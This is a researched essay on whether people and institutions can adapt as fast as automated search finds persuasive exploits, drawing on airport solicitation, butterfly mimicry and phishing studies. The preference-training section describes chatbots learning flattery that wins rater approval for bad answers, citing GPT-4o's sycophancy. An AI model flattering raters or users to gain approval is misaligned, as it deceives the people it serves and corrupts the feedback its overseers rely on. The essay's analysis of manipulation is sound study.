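# Whether human and cultural adaptation can keep pace with automated exploit search

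## What is the argument that people cannot adapt fast enough?

Most manipulative tricks work less well once enough people have encountered them, complained and warned their friends, so whoever was using them has to find new ones. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence suspect that software disrupts this pattern. A program can try thousands of messages, measure which ones people believe or approve of, and keep the most effective ones, possibly before anybody has complained about the first. People may not be able to learn to resist manipulation at that pace.

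The free flower at the airport is a trick that has mostly stopped working. In the 1970s the Hare Krishna Society, a religious movement, tried to raise money in American cities by chanting and begging in the street, but did badly because passers-by found the devotees strange. According to *Influence*, by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, members then tried pressing a flower into a traveller's hand, refusing to take it back because it was a gift, and only then asking for a donation. Many travellers paid, because people feel obliged to repay even a gift they never wanted. At O'Hare airport in Chicago, Cialdini followed one member as she collected discarded flowers from the rubbish bins for her companions to hand out again. Most of those flowers had already brought in donations from the people who threw them away. In WAMC's *Give and Take* (2012), Cialdini says the trick raised millions of dollars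 over a period of years.

Then travellers who had paid once learned to spot the robes and avoid the people wearing them. The Society told members to dress in ordinary clothes, and some carried flight bags, but by then too many travellers knew not to accept a present from a stranger in an airport.

The flower is an exploit, meaning an input that reliably makes people believe, choose or approve something they would reject if they judged it well. The last clause excludes honest persuasion, though some cases are debatable, such as a free cheese sample in a supermarket, which is also a gift. An exposure is one encounter between a person and an exploit, noticed or not. A traveller who hands over a dollar and walks off pleased has been exposed but has learned nothing from it. Adaptation is any change in a person, a culture or an institution that makes an exploit work less well. Automated search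 uses a program that tries many inputs, measures how people or a model of people respond, and keeps what works. The Krishnas, who had no such program, saw that begging failed and thought of something else.

### Three layers of adaptation

Adaptation to the flower happened in three places, at very different speeds.

The fastest adaptation was individual learning. A single bad encounter could be enough to teach someone, but it protected only that person, and only if they realised what had happened.

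Word of mouth, which includes jokes as well as warnings, is slower but can also protect people who have never encountered the trick. The Krishnas had been a fixture at Los Angeles International Airport since 1974, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Court bars Hare Krishnas from LAX solicitation*. By 1980 the comedy *Airplane!* was making fun of their fundraising, according to Newser's *Los Angeles Airport's Hare Krishna Ban Upheld* (2010). The joke only works if the audience already partly knows the routine, so the warning had presumably been spreading for some time.

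Institutions were the last to adapt. Airports confined the Krishnas to certain areas and warned travellers with signs and loudspeaker announcements, but outright bans took much longer. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *International Society for Krishna Consciousness v. Lee (1992)* recounts that New York's airport authority banned repeated requests for money inside its terminals in 1988, the Society sued, and the US Supreme Court upheld that part of the rule four years later. In Los Angeles, according to the airport's operator, Los Angeles World Airports, the city council passed its ban on 1 April 1997 and the California Supreme Court upheld it on 25 March 2010, almost 13 years later and some 36 years after the Krishnas arrived. These figures shouldn't be taken as typical, because free speech was at stake, though institutions often have good reasons to be slow.

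The trick had also changed in the meantime. By 2010 about a hundred people from at least fifteen groups were regularly asking for money at the airport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. can bar Hare Krishnas from panhandling at airports, court rules*. Solicitors in the international terminal approached newly arrived foreigners who spoke little English, and some copied the hats and jackets of the official guides. These travellers had probably never seen *Airplane!* or heard a friend complain about the flowers. A population can be well adapted on average while newcomers who have not adapted keep arriving.

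### Preference training

Much of the worry about automated search concerns how companies train chatbots. A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers use preference training to teach it to produce answers that human raters prefer. A rater typically reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and developers use these judgments in training.

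Human raters are slow and cost money, so developers seldom ask them about every answer. Instead, developers use a large batch of the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers in the raters' place. The chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, and the cycle repeats. The best-known form of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

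Training a model on raters' approval is automated search, even though nobody sets it up to deceive. Raters usually approve of answers because they are good, but they may also approve of one because it sounds confident or flatters the person asking. Training makes whatever raises the score more common. If a flattering phrase reliably wins approval for bad answers, it is an exploit, and a training run can find and reinforce it many times before a person looks at the results. The raters cannot adapt during the run because the reward model is a fixed copy of how they judged beforehand. They get another chance only if the developer asks them for new judgments. *Cognition spaces* (2026), a paper on natural and artificial minds, treats the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, its habit of flattering and agreeing with users, as a documented case of what can happen when ideas are "optimized for objectives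 other than human well-being".

### Doctorow's case for optimism

In *Persuasion, Adaptation, and the Arms Race for Your Attention*, a January 2018 column in the magazine *Locus*, the novelist Cory Doctorow argues that people worry too much about new persuasion technology. He starts with the painted slogans on old brick buildings that told passers-by to use Pear's Soap. They must once have sold soap, he reasons, because advertisers put them everywhere. People stopped responding after repetition and disappointment, and today's advertisers have to shout. People tired much faster of FarmVille, the Facebook game in which players tended a cartoon farm and pestered their friends to help, and of the headlines on the website Upworthy. Doctorow himself lost half a day to a browser game called Universal Paperclips before he abruptly lost interest.

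Doctorow accepts that some people never adapt. Most people find slot machines compelling at first and then dull, but a small minority never stop, and they spend enough to sustain the industry. FarmVille earned far less from each player, so once most players had adapted, its maker Zynga could no longer pay the people who might have found the next weakness to exploit. He applies the same reasoning to Cambridge Analytica, the firm that claimed credit for the Brexit vote and the 2016 US presidential election. Even if the claim were true, he argues, its methods would wear out, and the voters who stayed susceptible would be too few to win an election. He expects new manipulators with new tactics, but says of the public, "I do know that we'll have defenses". In *Persuasion, Adaptation, and the Arms Race for Your Attention* (2020), his introduction to a podcast reading of the column, he makes the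 general claim that a large share of any population eventually adapts to any stimulus.

This evidence is thin. Doctorow has no sales figures for the soap, and FarmVille may have declined because players became resistant to its methods or because they just got tired of the game and moved to others that used the same methods. Gizmodo's *Goodbye and Good Riddance to FarmVille* credits the game with 32 million daily players at its peak and says that Candy Crush Saga, Angry Birds and other free games with in-game purchases borrowed its methods. Doctorow wrote in 2018 that Zynga's share price was never coming back, but Stratechery noted that the games company Take-Two thought Zynga worth buying a few years later.

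I think the optimistic case is most exposed to automation in its argument about money. Doctorow argues that adaptation wins partly by cutting off attackers' income, because finding a new vulnerability takes expensive talent and a trick that no longer works doesn't bring in the money to hire it. A program that searches cheaply would remove much of that protection. Adapting "eventually" can also be too late, since an election happens on one day and a tactic that stops working the following spring may already have affected the result. Doctorow partly concedes this when he says there is money and power for anyone who gets through the defences "while it lasts".

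### Kokotajlo's doubt about speed

In *Persuasion Tools*, a post he labelled as speculation, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) considered whether AI would shift the balance towards persuaders. He did not expect a dramatic change. He thought progress would probably be gradual and slow, defences would improve too, and people's collective ability to work out what is true would get somewhat worse. One of his reasons for concern directly addresses Doctorow's point. In the version published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he agrees that people have grown wise to old propaganda, but argues that the old propagandists learned from late and noisy signals, if they learned at all, whereas the new tools can learn constantly from the whole population.

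In the forum discussion of the post, a commenter argued that the values that spread best under a new technology would probably resemble those that spread best just before it, so they should already be common and nothing very strange should turn up. Kokotajlo doubted that memetic evolution, the process by which ideas change and compete as people copy them, works that fast. Species need at least thousands of years to adapt to a changed environment. People copy ideas much faster than that, but this shortens the wait by only a few orders of magnitude. As an illustration, ten thousand years divided by a thousand is still ten years, and a training run takes weeks or months. If technology keeps accelerating and memetic evolution doesn't, the environment must at some point start changing faster than culture can adapt to it. He was not fully convinced that this hadn't already happened.

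He also admitted that he did not know the mathematics of such things, and that memetic evolution is speeding up too. Both admissions matter because the claim is about which of two rates is larger, and he estimated neither. His reply was about which values and beliefs take over a society, so applying it to resistance against particular tricks goes beyond what he said, although the extension is natural.

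*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence to AI, argues that societies have built up resistance to dangerous ideologies through experience. AI systems that generate and test cultural material at scale could leave societies too little time to develop such "antibodies". The paper presents this as a possibility and does not measure it.

### The argument, premise by premise

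Put together, the pessimistic argument runs as follows.

1. Resistance to an exploit requires prior exposure to it, whether one's own or that of somebody who passes on a warning.
2. Resistance spreads slowly through a population.
3. Automated search finds new exploits faster than resistance spreads.
4. Resistance to old exploits does not cover the new ones.

So people stay exploitable, because by the time most targets can resist one exploit, others that they cannot yet resist will be in use.

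The premise about prior exposure would be false if people could resist a trick that neither they nor anyone they know had ever met. General habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers or checking surprising claims with someone trustworthy, might make this possible. One remark that Kokotajlo quotes at the start of his post suggests that most people already ignore clever arguments and look at whether the speaker seems friendly. If so, they are harder to fool than the argument assumes, but also harder to convince of anything true.

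Of the argument's premises, the claim that warnings spread slowly is the one modern communications cast most doubt on. The networks that carry an exploit can also carry warnings about it, and the premise fails if those warnings reach most people before the exploit has done much harm. Tailored messages would make warnings less useful. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) argues that AI systems can fit persuasive strategies to specific individuals and groups. Every traveller at O'Hare got the same flower, so one traveller's story was useful to the next. If each target gets a different approach, one target's story may not help the others.

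Machines can copy and vary ideas quickly and with little effort, as *Cognition spaces* points out, but producing messages is different from finding ones that work. To learn which variants fool people, a program needs either responses from people, which take time to collect, or a model of people, which may be wrong. An answer that scores high with a reward model but doesn't impress actual raters is not an exploit in the sense used here. The premise that search finds exploits quickly would also fail if there were few left to find.

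The last premise would be false if exploits came in only a few kinds, so that learning to resist one protected people against similar ones. The Krishna case offers evidence for and against this. Travellers who had learned about the flower were not taken in by the same request from someone in ordinary clothes, so their resistance covered at least one variation. But Cialdini stresses that people learned to avoid the Krishnas without ever learning to resist a gift. He reports that when the Disabled American Veterans mailed a plain appeal, about 18 percent of recipients donated, compared with 35 percent when the envelope also contained free address labels.

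## Why does a trick lose force as it becomes common?

By the time travellers stopped falling for the airport flower, it was common in two senses. It made up a large share of the gifts that strangers offered in airports, and many travellers had already met it several times. Either can happen without the other, though people often confuse them. A retired fraud investigator who has seen thousands of fake invoices may now get one a year, while a teenager with her first phone, who has never seen a scam text, may get twenty in a week. Frequency dependence means that a tactic's effectiveness varies with its current share of the messages people meet, whereas what a person learns from exposure depends on their past encounters with the tactic.

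Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) separated the two in an experiment on phishing, the use of emails that imitate a trusted sender to obtain private information such as passwords. Participants trained on batches in which 25, 50 or 75 percent of the emails were phishing. They all then sorted new emails of which 20 percent were phishing, so only their history differed, not the current share. Those who had trained on more phishing caught more of it but also flagged more legitimate emails, which suggests that at least part of what they learned was general suspicion.

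### The share at which trust stops paying

Even a person with no memory of past tricks has a reason to care about the current share. Suppose someone receives messages that all look alike. Trusting an honest one gains b, trusting a deceptive one costs c, and ignoring a message gains and costs nothing. If a share q of the messages is deceptive, trusting them brings on average

(1 − q)b − qc

per message, which is above zero as long as q is below b/(b + c).

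With b = 1 and c = 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. When 1 percent of messages are deceptive, the person gains 0.80 per message by trusting them all. At 5 percent the gains and losses cancel, and at 20 percent the person loses 3 per message and should stop trusting them. A deceiver facing such a person succeeds every time below the threshold and never above it. The threshold depends heavily on the harm. It drops to 1 percent if c is 99 and rises to 50 percent if c is 1.

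Real messages carry clues, such as an odd address or a strange request, so a reader can judge each message separately instead of accepting or refusing them all. A sensible reader should refuse a message when its clues are more than (1 − q)b/(qc) times as likely to appear in a deceptive message as in an honest one. With the same b and c, that ratio is about 5 when 1 percent of messages are deceptive and about 0.2 when 20 percent are. The reader should therefore require fairly strong evidence to refuse a message when deception is rare, but refuse even messages that look fairly honest when it is common. As a result, even a perfectly sensible reader will miss a larger proportion of deceptive messages when they are rare.

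### Butterflies that copy a toxic neighbour

Biologists have studied the same problem in animals for over a century. In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species copies a harmful one. A bird that has tasted a bitter butterfly avoids that wing pattern afterwards, which gives some protection to edible butterflies with the same pattern. A scam does the reverse by passing off something harmful as harmless, but both tricks work less well as they become more common. The larger the share of edible butterflies among those with the pattern, the more a bird stands to gain by trying one.

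Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, compared two sites with different mixes of toxic butterflies and edible mimics. They presumed that the tropical butterfly *Adelpha iphiclus* is toxic, because its caterpillars eat plants rich in alkaloids, and that the nearly identical *Adelpha serpa* is its edible mimic. For comparison, they included *Junonia evarete*, an edible butterfly that looks quite different. They made paper butterflies with printed wings and plasticine bodies, which keep the mark of a bird's beak. At each site they put out 500 copies of each species across 100 patches of forest and checked them daily for four days.

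| | Costa Rica | Ecuador |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic butterflies counted in the wild | 36 | 84 |
| Mimics counted in the wild | 22 | 1 |
| Attacks on paper copies of the toxic species | 30 | 10 |
| Attacks on paper copies of the mimic | 56 | 9 |
| Attacks on paper copies of *Junonia* | 52 | 17 |

In Costa Rica, where the mimic was almost as common as the toxic species, birds attacked copies of it about as often as copies of the plainly edible butterfly, so the resemblance gave it no protection. In Ecuador, where the mimic was very rare, birds avoided copies of it as much as copies of the toxic species.

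The Costa Rican birds attacked the mimic while mostly avoiding its neighbour, which the simple threshold does not allow for. Birds that could not tell the species apart would have attacked both or neither. They had apparently learned to use a slight difference in the white of the wings. A reader of messages can do something similar by checking them. If a check always gives the right answer but reduces the reader's gain by k, it beats blind trust as soon as qc is greater than k. With c = 19 and k = 0.19, that happens once more than 1 percent of messages are deceptive, well before the 5 percent at which trust stops being worthwhile. So a trick may lose its force because people start looking more closely, long before they give up on the kind of message it imitates.

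The comparison covers only two sites, and the Ecuadorian result rests on 19 attacks. Even if birds there had shared the Costa Rican preference for the mimic, a split at least this favourable to the mimic would have come up by chance roughly one time in ten. Most of the Ecuadorian butterfly count came from traps, which the mimic rarely enters, although netting by hand gave 15 toxic butterflies and no mimics. Finkbeiner and colleagues add that the bird populations may differ. It is also hard to tell whether the Costa Rican birds were responding to the mix of butterflies over the last few weeks or over several seasons. In the three months before that experiment, the researchers saw one toxic butterfly and twelve mimics, a much higher share of mimics than in the 18-month total, but birds may remember a bad meal for over a year.

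The ratio may not be the right quantity to consider. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* describes a simulation in which the absolute number of toxic prey set the level of protection, and adding mimics often did no harm. Earlier experiments had kept the total number of prey constant, so each added mimic replaced a toxic animal. The difference matters for email, because a scammer adds fakes without removing honest messages. The threshold b/(b + c) still holds for a reader who judges each message by itself, but it may not hold for one who is short of time and has to choose which messages to open.

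### Why variety pays

A mimic loses protection as it becomes common, because predators have more chances to learn that its pattern is often harmless. A rare variant that copies a different toxic species does better until it too becomes common. Frequency dependence therefore favours many different rare mimics over a single common one.

The same calculation works for messages. Suppose people receive 190 honest parcel notices, and an attacker adds 50 fake ones. Fakes are now 21 percent of all parcel notices, far above the 5 percent threshold, and people stop trusting parcel notices. If the attacker instead spreads the 50 fakes evenly across ten kinds of message, each with 190 honest examples, then fakes are only 2.6 percent of each kind, and people go on trusting all ten kinds. The number of fakes an attacker can send before trust collapses grows in proportion to the number of kinds of message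 the attacker can imitate.

Field counts roughly match this reasoning. *Does spatial variation in predation pressure modulate selection for aposematism?* reports 15,074 butterflies, including 1,405 from 16 toxic species (about 88 per species) and 61 from 15 mimic species (about four per species). These counts can't show that frequency dependence caused the pattern. The theory also predicts mimic species with several forms, but these are fairly rare in nature.

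A mimic whose disguise is becoming less effective can also develop the defence it was faking. *Mimicry in viceroy butterflies is dependent on abundance of the model queen* (Prudic, Timmermann and colleagues, 2019) reports that viceroys, which resemble the unpalatable queen butterfly, carry more chemical defences and taste worse to predators where queens are scarce, so their warning is true there. The nearest human case would be a seller who improves a product after a false claim about it stops working.

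### Rare attacks in an inbox

The evidence from butterflies shows that a trick works badly when it is common. Research on attention suggests that a rare trick works even better than the threshold alone would predict, because people miss rare targets more often than their rarity justifies. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested how the rarity of email attacks affects their success. Participants did simulated clerical work in which they handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of each person's emails (3, 15 or 60 attacks). Attacks at the 1 percent rate were significantly more likely to succeed, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. On such a curve, accuracy drops by about the same amount each time the share of attacks halves, so going from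 2 percent to 1 percent lowers accuracy about as much as going from 20 percent to 10.

The study was small, with 33 student participants according to *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post by the security company Kaspersky. If the three groups were equal in size, the result for the rarest attacks depends on eleven people and about 33 attacks in total.

Even a sensible reader misses a larger share of attacks when they are rare, so a higher miss rate alone doesn't show that people do worse than they should. To show that, a study has to find either that people lose the ability to tell targets from other items, or that they become so reluctant to report a target that the extra misses outweigh the false alarms they avoid. Ordinary visual search offers some evidence of the second. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people looked for targets in images.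 They found 58 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 40 percent when a tenth did. Their false alarms fell from about 2 percent to 0.4 percent. Over a thousand images with a hundred targets, that means roughly 18 more misses and 14 fewer false alarms. This is close to a fair trade if the two mistakes are equally harmful, but a very bad one if a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, as in the example above.

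Training doesn't obviously help. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, people missed 29 percent of targets when targets made up half the cases and 13 percent when they were more common, and the trainees did no better than novices. *You shall not pass*, a study of spotting fake identity cards, found that people made more mistakes on whichever was rarer, cards with a photograph that matched the owner or cards with one that didn't. People seem to favour the answer that has usually been right, even when that means being suspicious.

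The evidence from email and network security is more mixed:

- Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, had 24 people watch a stream of network addresses for 40 minutes and press a key when one repeated. They caught 83 percent of the repeats when these appeared in 20 percent of updates and 72 percent when they appeared in 5 percent. Almost all of the difference came from the fast version of the task, where detection fell from 77 to 56 percent. In the slow version it stayed at 89 percent. The statistical test for this difference between the versions narrowly missed the usual standard, with only six people in each condition.
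- Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that a low share of phishing can reduce sensitivity, the ability to tell phishing from honest email however suspicious a person is. This is the kind of loss that a sensible threshold can't explain. But detection was close to chance in all three of their experiments, which leaves little ability to lose.
- Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, a master's thesis, tried to replicate the earlier findings with real emails and a larger set of them. Phishing made up 1, 3, 5 or 20 percent. Neither sensitivity, nor readiness to call an email phishing, nor the miss rate differed significantly between the groups.

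The failed replication covers the same range as Sawyer and Hancock's experiment and uses more realistic material, so it deserves weight. The prevalence effect has good support from visual search studies, but its size is still unclear in email, where a reader has to judge whether a message makes sense as well as notice it.

More data on the effect of prevalence would help, but few studies can supply it. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* notes that testing realistic phishing rates requires participants to read far more emails, and it used equal numbers of phishing and honest ones. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) did not test the effect of prevalence either. Its participants called 25.3 percent of phishing emails legitimate and 11.2 percent of legitimate emails phishing. Their overall accuracy of 82.1 percent implies that about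 half the emails were phishing, so they leaned towards trust even when deception was very common. Outside the laboratory, with c at 19 times b, that would be ruinous, but study participants don't lose money when they click.

### What an attacker gains by rotating tricks

An attacker who keeps each trick rare and moves on before it becomes familiar could stay below the level at which people grow wary. Rarity makes trust a sensible policy and, if the prevalence effect holds for email, also makes people worse at catching the attacks that do arrive. Sawyer and Hancock point out that someone could deliberately create this weakness in an opponent, and it also arises when a filter removes most attacks before anybody reads them.

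Rotating among tricks makes each one rarer but doesn't reduce the total share of attacks. In the parcel example, 200 fakes spread across the ten kinds of message make up 9.5 percent of each kind, and people should stop trusting any of them. The email experiments varied the total share of attacks, but none compared one common trick with many rare ones at the same total. They therefore support the idea that attacking seldom helps an attacker. The case for attacking often with constantly changing tricks depends on people keeping a separate tally for each kind of message, as birds seem to do for each wing pattern. Participants whom Singh and colleagues trained on more phishing also became more suspicious of honest email, so people probably don't keep these tallies fully separate.

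An attacker who rarely attacks profits less, unless each success is worth a lot. Automated search that uses few resources eases this limit, but only until the attacks together become noticeable.

### How people differ from birds

Unlike birds, people can warn each other about a trick, and a warning raises a person's estimate of q without exposure to the trick. Some organisations try to speed up these warnings by showing staff which emails their colleagues have reported. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing research, lists a laboratory experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which 438 undergraduates each judged ten emails. The warnings varied in how many people had reported the email, who they were, how accurate their reports had been, and whether the reader was told about that accuracy. Warnings like these require somebody to notice the trick first.

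Birds get better feedback on their mistakes than people do. A bird that bites a toxic butterfly learns of its mistake at once from the taste, and one that bites a mimic gets a meal. A bird learns nothing from an edible butterfly it leaves alone, and mimics depend on that mistake, but a hungry bird will occasionally try one and discover that it is edible. A person who trusts a deceptive message may find out months later or never. Sawyer and colleagues remark that in network security a successful attack "may leave no trace". A person who wrongly ignores an honest message often gets no feedback either.

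Someone who discovers only some of the deceptions will count the others as honest messages, so the share they perceive is q multiplied by the fraction they discover. If they discover one in four, they will think deception has reached the 5 percent threshold only when 20 percent of their messages are deceptive. By then, with b = 1 and c = 19, they are losing an average of 3 per message they trust.

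## How do individuals learn to recognise persuasion tactics, and do they remember?

People can learn from the deceptions they discover, even if they miss others, and from what other people tell them. Marketing researchers use the term "persuasion knowledge" for the resulting beliefs about persuaders' tactics and how to cope with them. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that theories of persuasion had ignored this knowledge, and described how people develop and use it.

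A shopper who wants a mattress knows a little about springs and foam, which is knowledge of the topic. She knows that the shop belongs to a large chain and that its staff earn commission, which is knowledge of the persuader. Her persuasion knowledge is what she knows about how salespeople work and how she can respond. When she hesitates over the price, the salesman goes to ask his manager for a favour and comes back with 15 percent off. She is grateful and buys the mattress.

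A year later, a friend who used to work there tells her that staff could give the discount to anybody and that the walk to the manager's office was for show. In the model, a familiar act changes meaning when a person first sees it as a tactic, as she does now. The next time a salesman goes to find his manager, she will wonder why, and she may ask for a bigger discount or compare prices elsewhere.

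She had probably seen the routine before without learning from it, and she learned this time only because somebody explained it. Her new knowledge could also mislead her, because in some shops the manager really does have to approve a discount. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, count people's assumptions about what marketers want as part of persuasion knowledge, and these can be wrong. People can also cope with a sales attempt without refusing it. Friestad and Wright describe consumers using sales attempts to refine their opinions of both the product and the seller, and the mattress may still have been a good buy.

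### Learning over a lifetime

Young children can usually tell an advertisement from a programme before they understand that the advertiser is trying to change what they want. Telling them that something is an advertisement has had mixed effects on their awareness of persuasion, and age may matter less than other differences between children.

People also learn tactics by using them. According to a set of lecture notes, *Persuasion and attitude change*, people in the model can switch easily between persuading and being persuaded, and they keep their knowledge when they do. A child who has learned to ask for a puppy before asking for a hamster may recognise the same tactic when a salesman uses it years later.

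People encounter more persuaders as they grow older, but nobody may ever explain the tactics to them. Eisend and Tarrahi (2022), in *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, found a nonlinear relationship between marketers' actions and persuasion knowledge, so more marketing doesn't simply produce more knowledge. The effect of old age is harder to assess, because the large field trials tested employees and many laboratory studies tested students. Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020), in *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, chose their sample size with a comparison of younger and older adults in mind, but their first participants were 97 students aged 18 to 27.

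### What a label does

A label can change how somebody understands a message before they act on it. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers on telling people that a company had paid for what they were reading or watching. Disclosure made people more likely to recognise the content as advertising, and it increased their persuasion knowledge and resistance. It also lowered their opinion of the brand and the source, and made the content seem less credible.

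These results support the model, but people can become more resistant without becoming better judges. A label may lower their opinion of an accurate advertisement as well as a misleading one. Nelson's article on teaching persuasion knowledge through parodies of advertisements describes scrutiny and scepticism as defences that people acquire along with this knowledge. Scepticism takes less time and effort than scrutiny, but people also apply it to honest claims, as Singh and colleagues' participants did. Somebody also has to spot a tactic before anyone can label it or warn about it.

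### Practice at work

The best evidence on how much people learn from practice comes from employers who send their staff fake phishing emails. An employee who clicks the link usually lands on a page that explains the test and how to spot such emails. This page gives corrective feedback, meaning it shows people that they were fooled and what fooled them. The feedback arrives within seconds of the mistake, so if people learn quickly from experience anywhere, they should do so here.

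Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated phishing tests in 2023 on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. The organisation randomly divided its staff into five groups and sent each person one fake email a month. In one group, people who clicked saw an ordinary error page that didn't reveal the trick. In the other four groups, people who clicked got a lesson. It was either a page to read or a set of questions to answer, and it gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

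The groups that received lessons clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the group that saw error pages. After adjusting for the choice of email and other differences, Ho and colleagues estimated that the lessons reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5 percent. The choice of email made far more difference. A message about their Outlook password got 1.8 percent of recipients to click, while one about a change to the vacation policy got 30.8 percent. An attacker who switched from the first to the second would gain 29 percentage points, about 17 times the average reduction from training.

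The 1.7-point average probably understates a lesson's effect on the person who sees it, because it includes many employees who had not yet seen one. Employees saw a lesson only after clicking, so just a tenth had seen one after the first month and a little over half by the end. This delay is also a weakness of learning from one's own mistakes, because people who have not yet made one stay untaught.

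Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once, including hundreds who avoided the first seven emails and fell for the eighth. If all employees had been equally likely to click, the figure would have been roughly two thirds. Some employees are evidently more careful than others, but the clicks didn't come from a small gullible minority.

In *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested whether teaching people in advance works better. They studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company between December 2024 and April 2025. Some watched fifteen short videos and took a quiz, others also practised on sample emails, and a small control group had no training until after the test. Everybody then received one fake phishing email. Of the trained employees, 10.5 percent clicked, compared with 9.8 percent of the untrained.

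The title is stronger than these results support. The control group had only 462 people, so by a rough calculation the results are compatible with anything from a 2-point benefit to a 3.5-point harm. The study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health. Trained employees clicked about 5 points less often than untrained ones on the hardest emails and about 4 points more often on the easiest. Training may direct attention towards sophisticated tricks and away from crude ones, but each comparison includes even fewer untrained people. Rozema and Davis add that the same vendor supplied the lessons and the emails, which may have exaggerated the benefit on the hardest ones.

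*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. It followed more than 1,300 employees through a year of fake emails with immediate feedback, and reports that susceptibility fell by 52 percent within six to eight months. Without an untrained group that receives the same emails, though, it is hard to tell whether people learned or the emails became less tempting. The San Diego results show how much emails can vary in this respect. The paper also reports that about 70 percent of those who fell for one email did not fall for another, but chance alone could produce this result. Each person received about ten emails, and 35.5 percent fell for at least one. If everybody were equally susceptible and nobody learned anything, about 80 percent of those who fell for one would never fall for a second.

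### Falling for the same thing again

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* also examines the records of 17 fake phishing campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who had not clicked. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or how well they understand computers. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

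We can't tell from the records whether the lesson did harm, because everybody who clicked saw one. The San Diego trial compared people who saw a lesson after clicking with people who saw nothing, and found that the lesson had a small benefit. Both findings could be true if clicking is habit-forming and a lesson only partly breaks the habit. The researchers suggest another possibility, that a friendly page with no penalty teaches people that clicking is safe.

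The content of the lesson seems to matter. The increase was about 6.2 points with the plainest pages, 1.3 points when the page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited, and almost zero when the page also urged people to report such emails. But these pages accompanied different phishing emails and were not randomly assigned, so the emails may explain some of the difference.

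The most troubling result is that people who had clicked on one email were more likely to click on another, especially if it used the same methods of pressure. The researchers coded each email for these methods, such as urgency, authority or an offer of money. A previous click raised the chance of another by 4.1 points when the two emails had no methods in common and by 11.1 points when they used the same ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people learned to resist a kind of trick by falling for it once.

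The pattern may reflect a lasting trait rather than a failure to learn. Someone who is always anxious about deadlines will keep clicking on urgent emails, and adjusting for how often that person clicks overall won't fully remove the pattern. Still, the pattern is poor evidence that one bad experience protects people against similar tricks.

### How quickly protection fades

Ho and colleagues review several studies in which people scored better on security quizzes straight after a course, but the improvement had gone after four or five months. In another study it lasted only one month. If resistance to a trick disappears after five months, an attacker with six tricks could use each for a month and then start again with the first. People often relearn something faster than they first learned it, so the second round might work less well.

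Quizzes measure what people know, which can differ from what they do when handling email. Ho and colleagues could test whether behaviour changes with time since training because UC San Diego Health also requires a yearly security course, which employees take at different times of year. On any test day, some had finished the course within the past month and others were more than a year out of date. The two groups clicked about equally often. The estimated odds of clicking fell by only 0.2 percent for each month since the course, whereas they would have risen if the training were fading. Rozema and Davis also saw no trend over the four months after their training, although they judged this by looking at a graph.

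A flat line like this doesn't mean that protection lasts. If the course had worked and then worn off, people who had just taken it would have done better than the rest. Either it never affected what people clicked on or the effect vanished within weeks. Neither trial can show how fast substantial resistance fades, because neither course produced it.

### What people need in order to learn

To learn from a trick, a person has to notice that something happened. Staff who saw an error page after clicking had no reason to connect it with a trick, and the shopper had no reason to question her discount. Much of what training achieves may come from prompting people to notice. In a trial by Lain and colleagues that Ho and colleagues describe, employees who got lessons did no better afterwards than those who got only emails warning them of consequences if they failed future tests. The lessons and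 the emails both reminded employees that phishing exists.

Corrective feedback should help more than a reminder because it explains the trick, but the evidence for this is mixed. In San Diego, no type of lesson was consistently better, and advice about the exact email that had fooled someone had no clear advantage over general tips. Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than others who were offered one, but this may be because careful people are more willing to answer all the questions. Ho and colleagues reply that finishing a page of text brought no such benefit. This weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because reading to the end of a page takes less effort. Feedback probably helps when people engage with it, but they seldom do. People whose job is to rate AI answers may get no feedback of this kind.

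In the laboratory, people learn more from several rounds of training than from one. At work, the effect of repetition depends on what people repeat. Among San Diego employees, each additional page of training text completed was associated with 18.5 percent higher odds of clicking on a later phishing link, although only people who kept clicking had the chance to complete several pages. Repeated exposure without useful feedback could just as easily make clicking routine.

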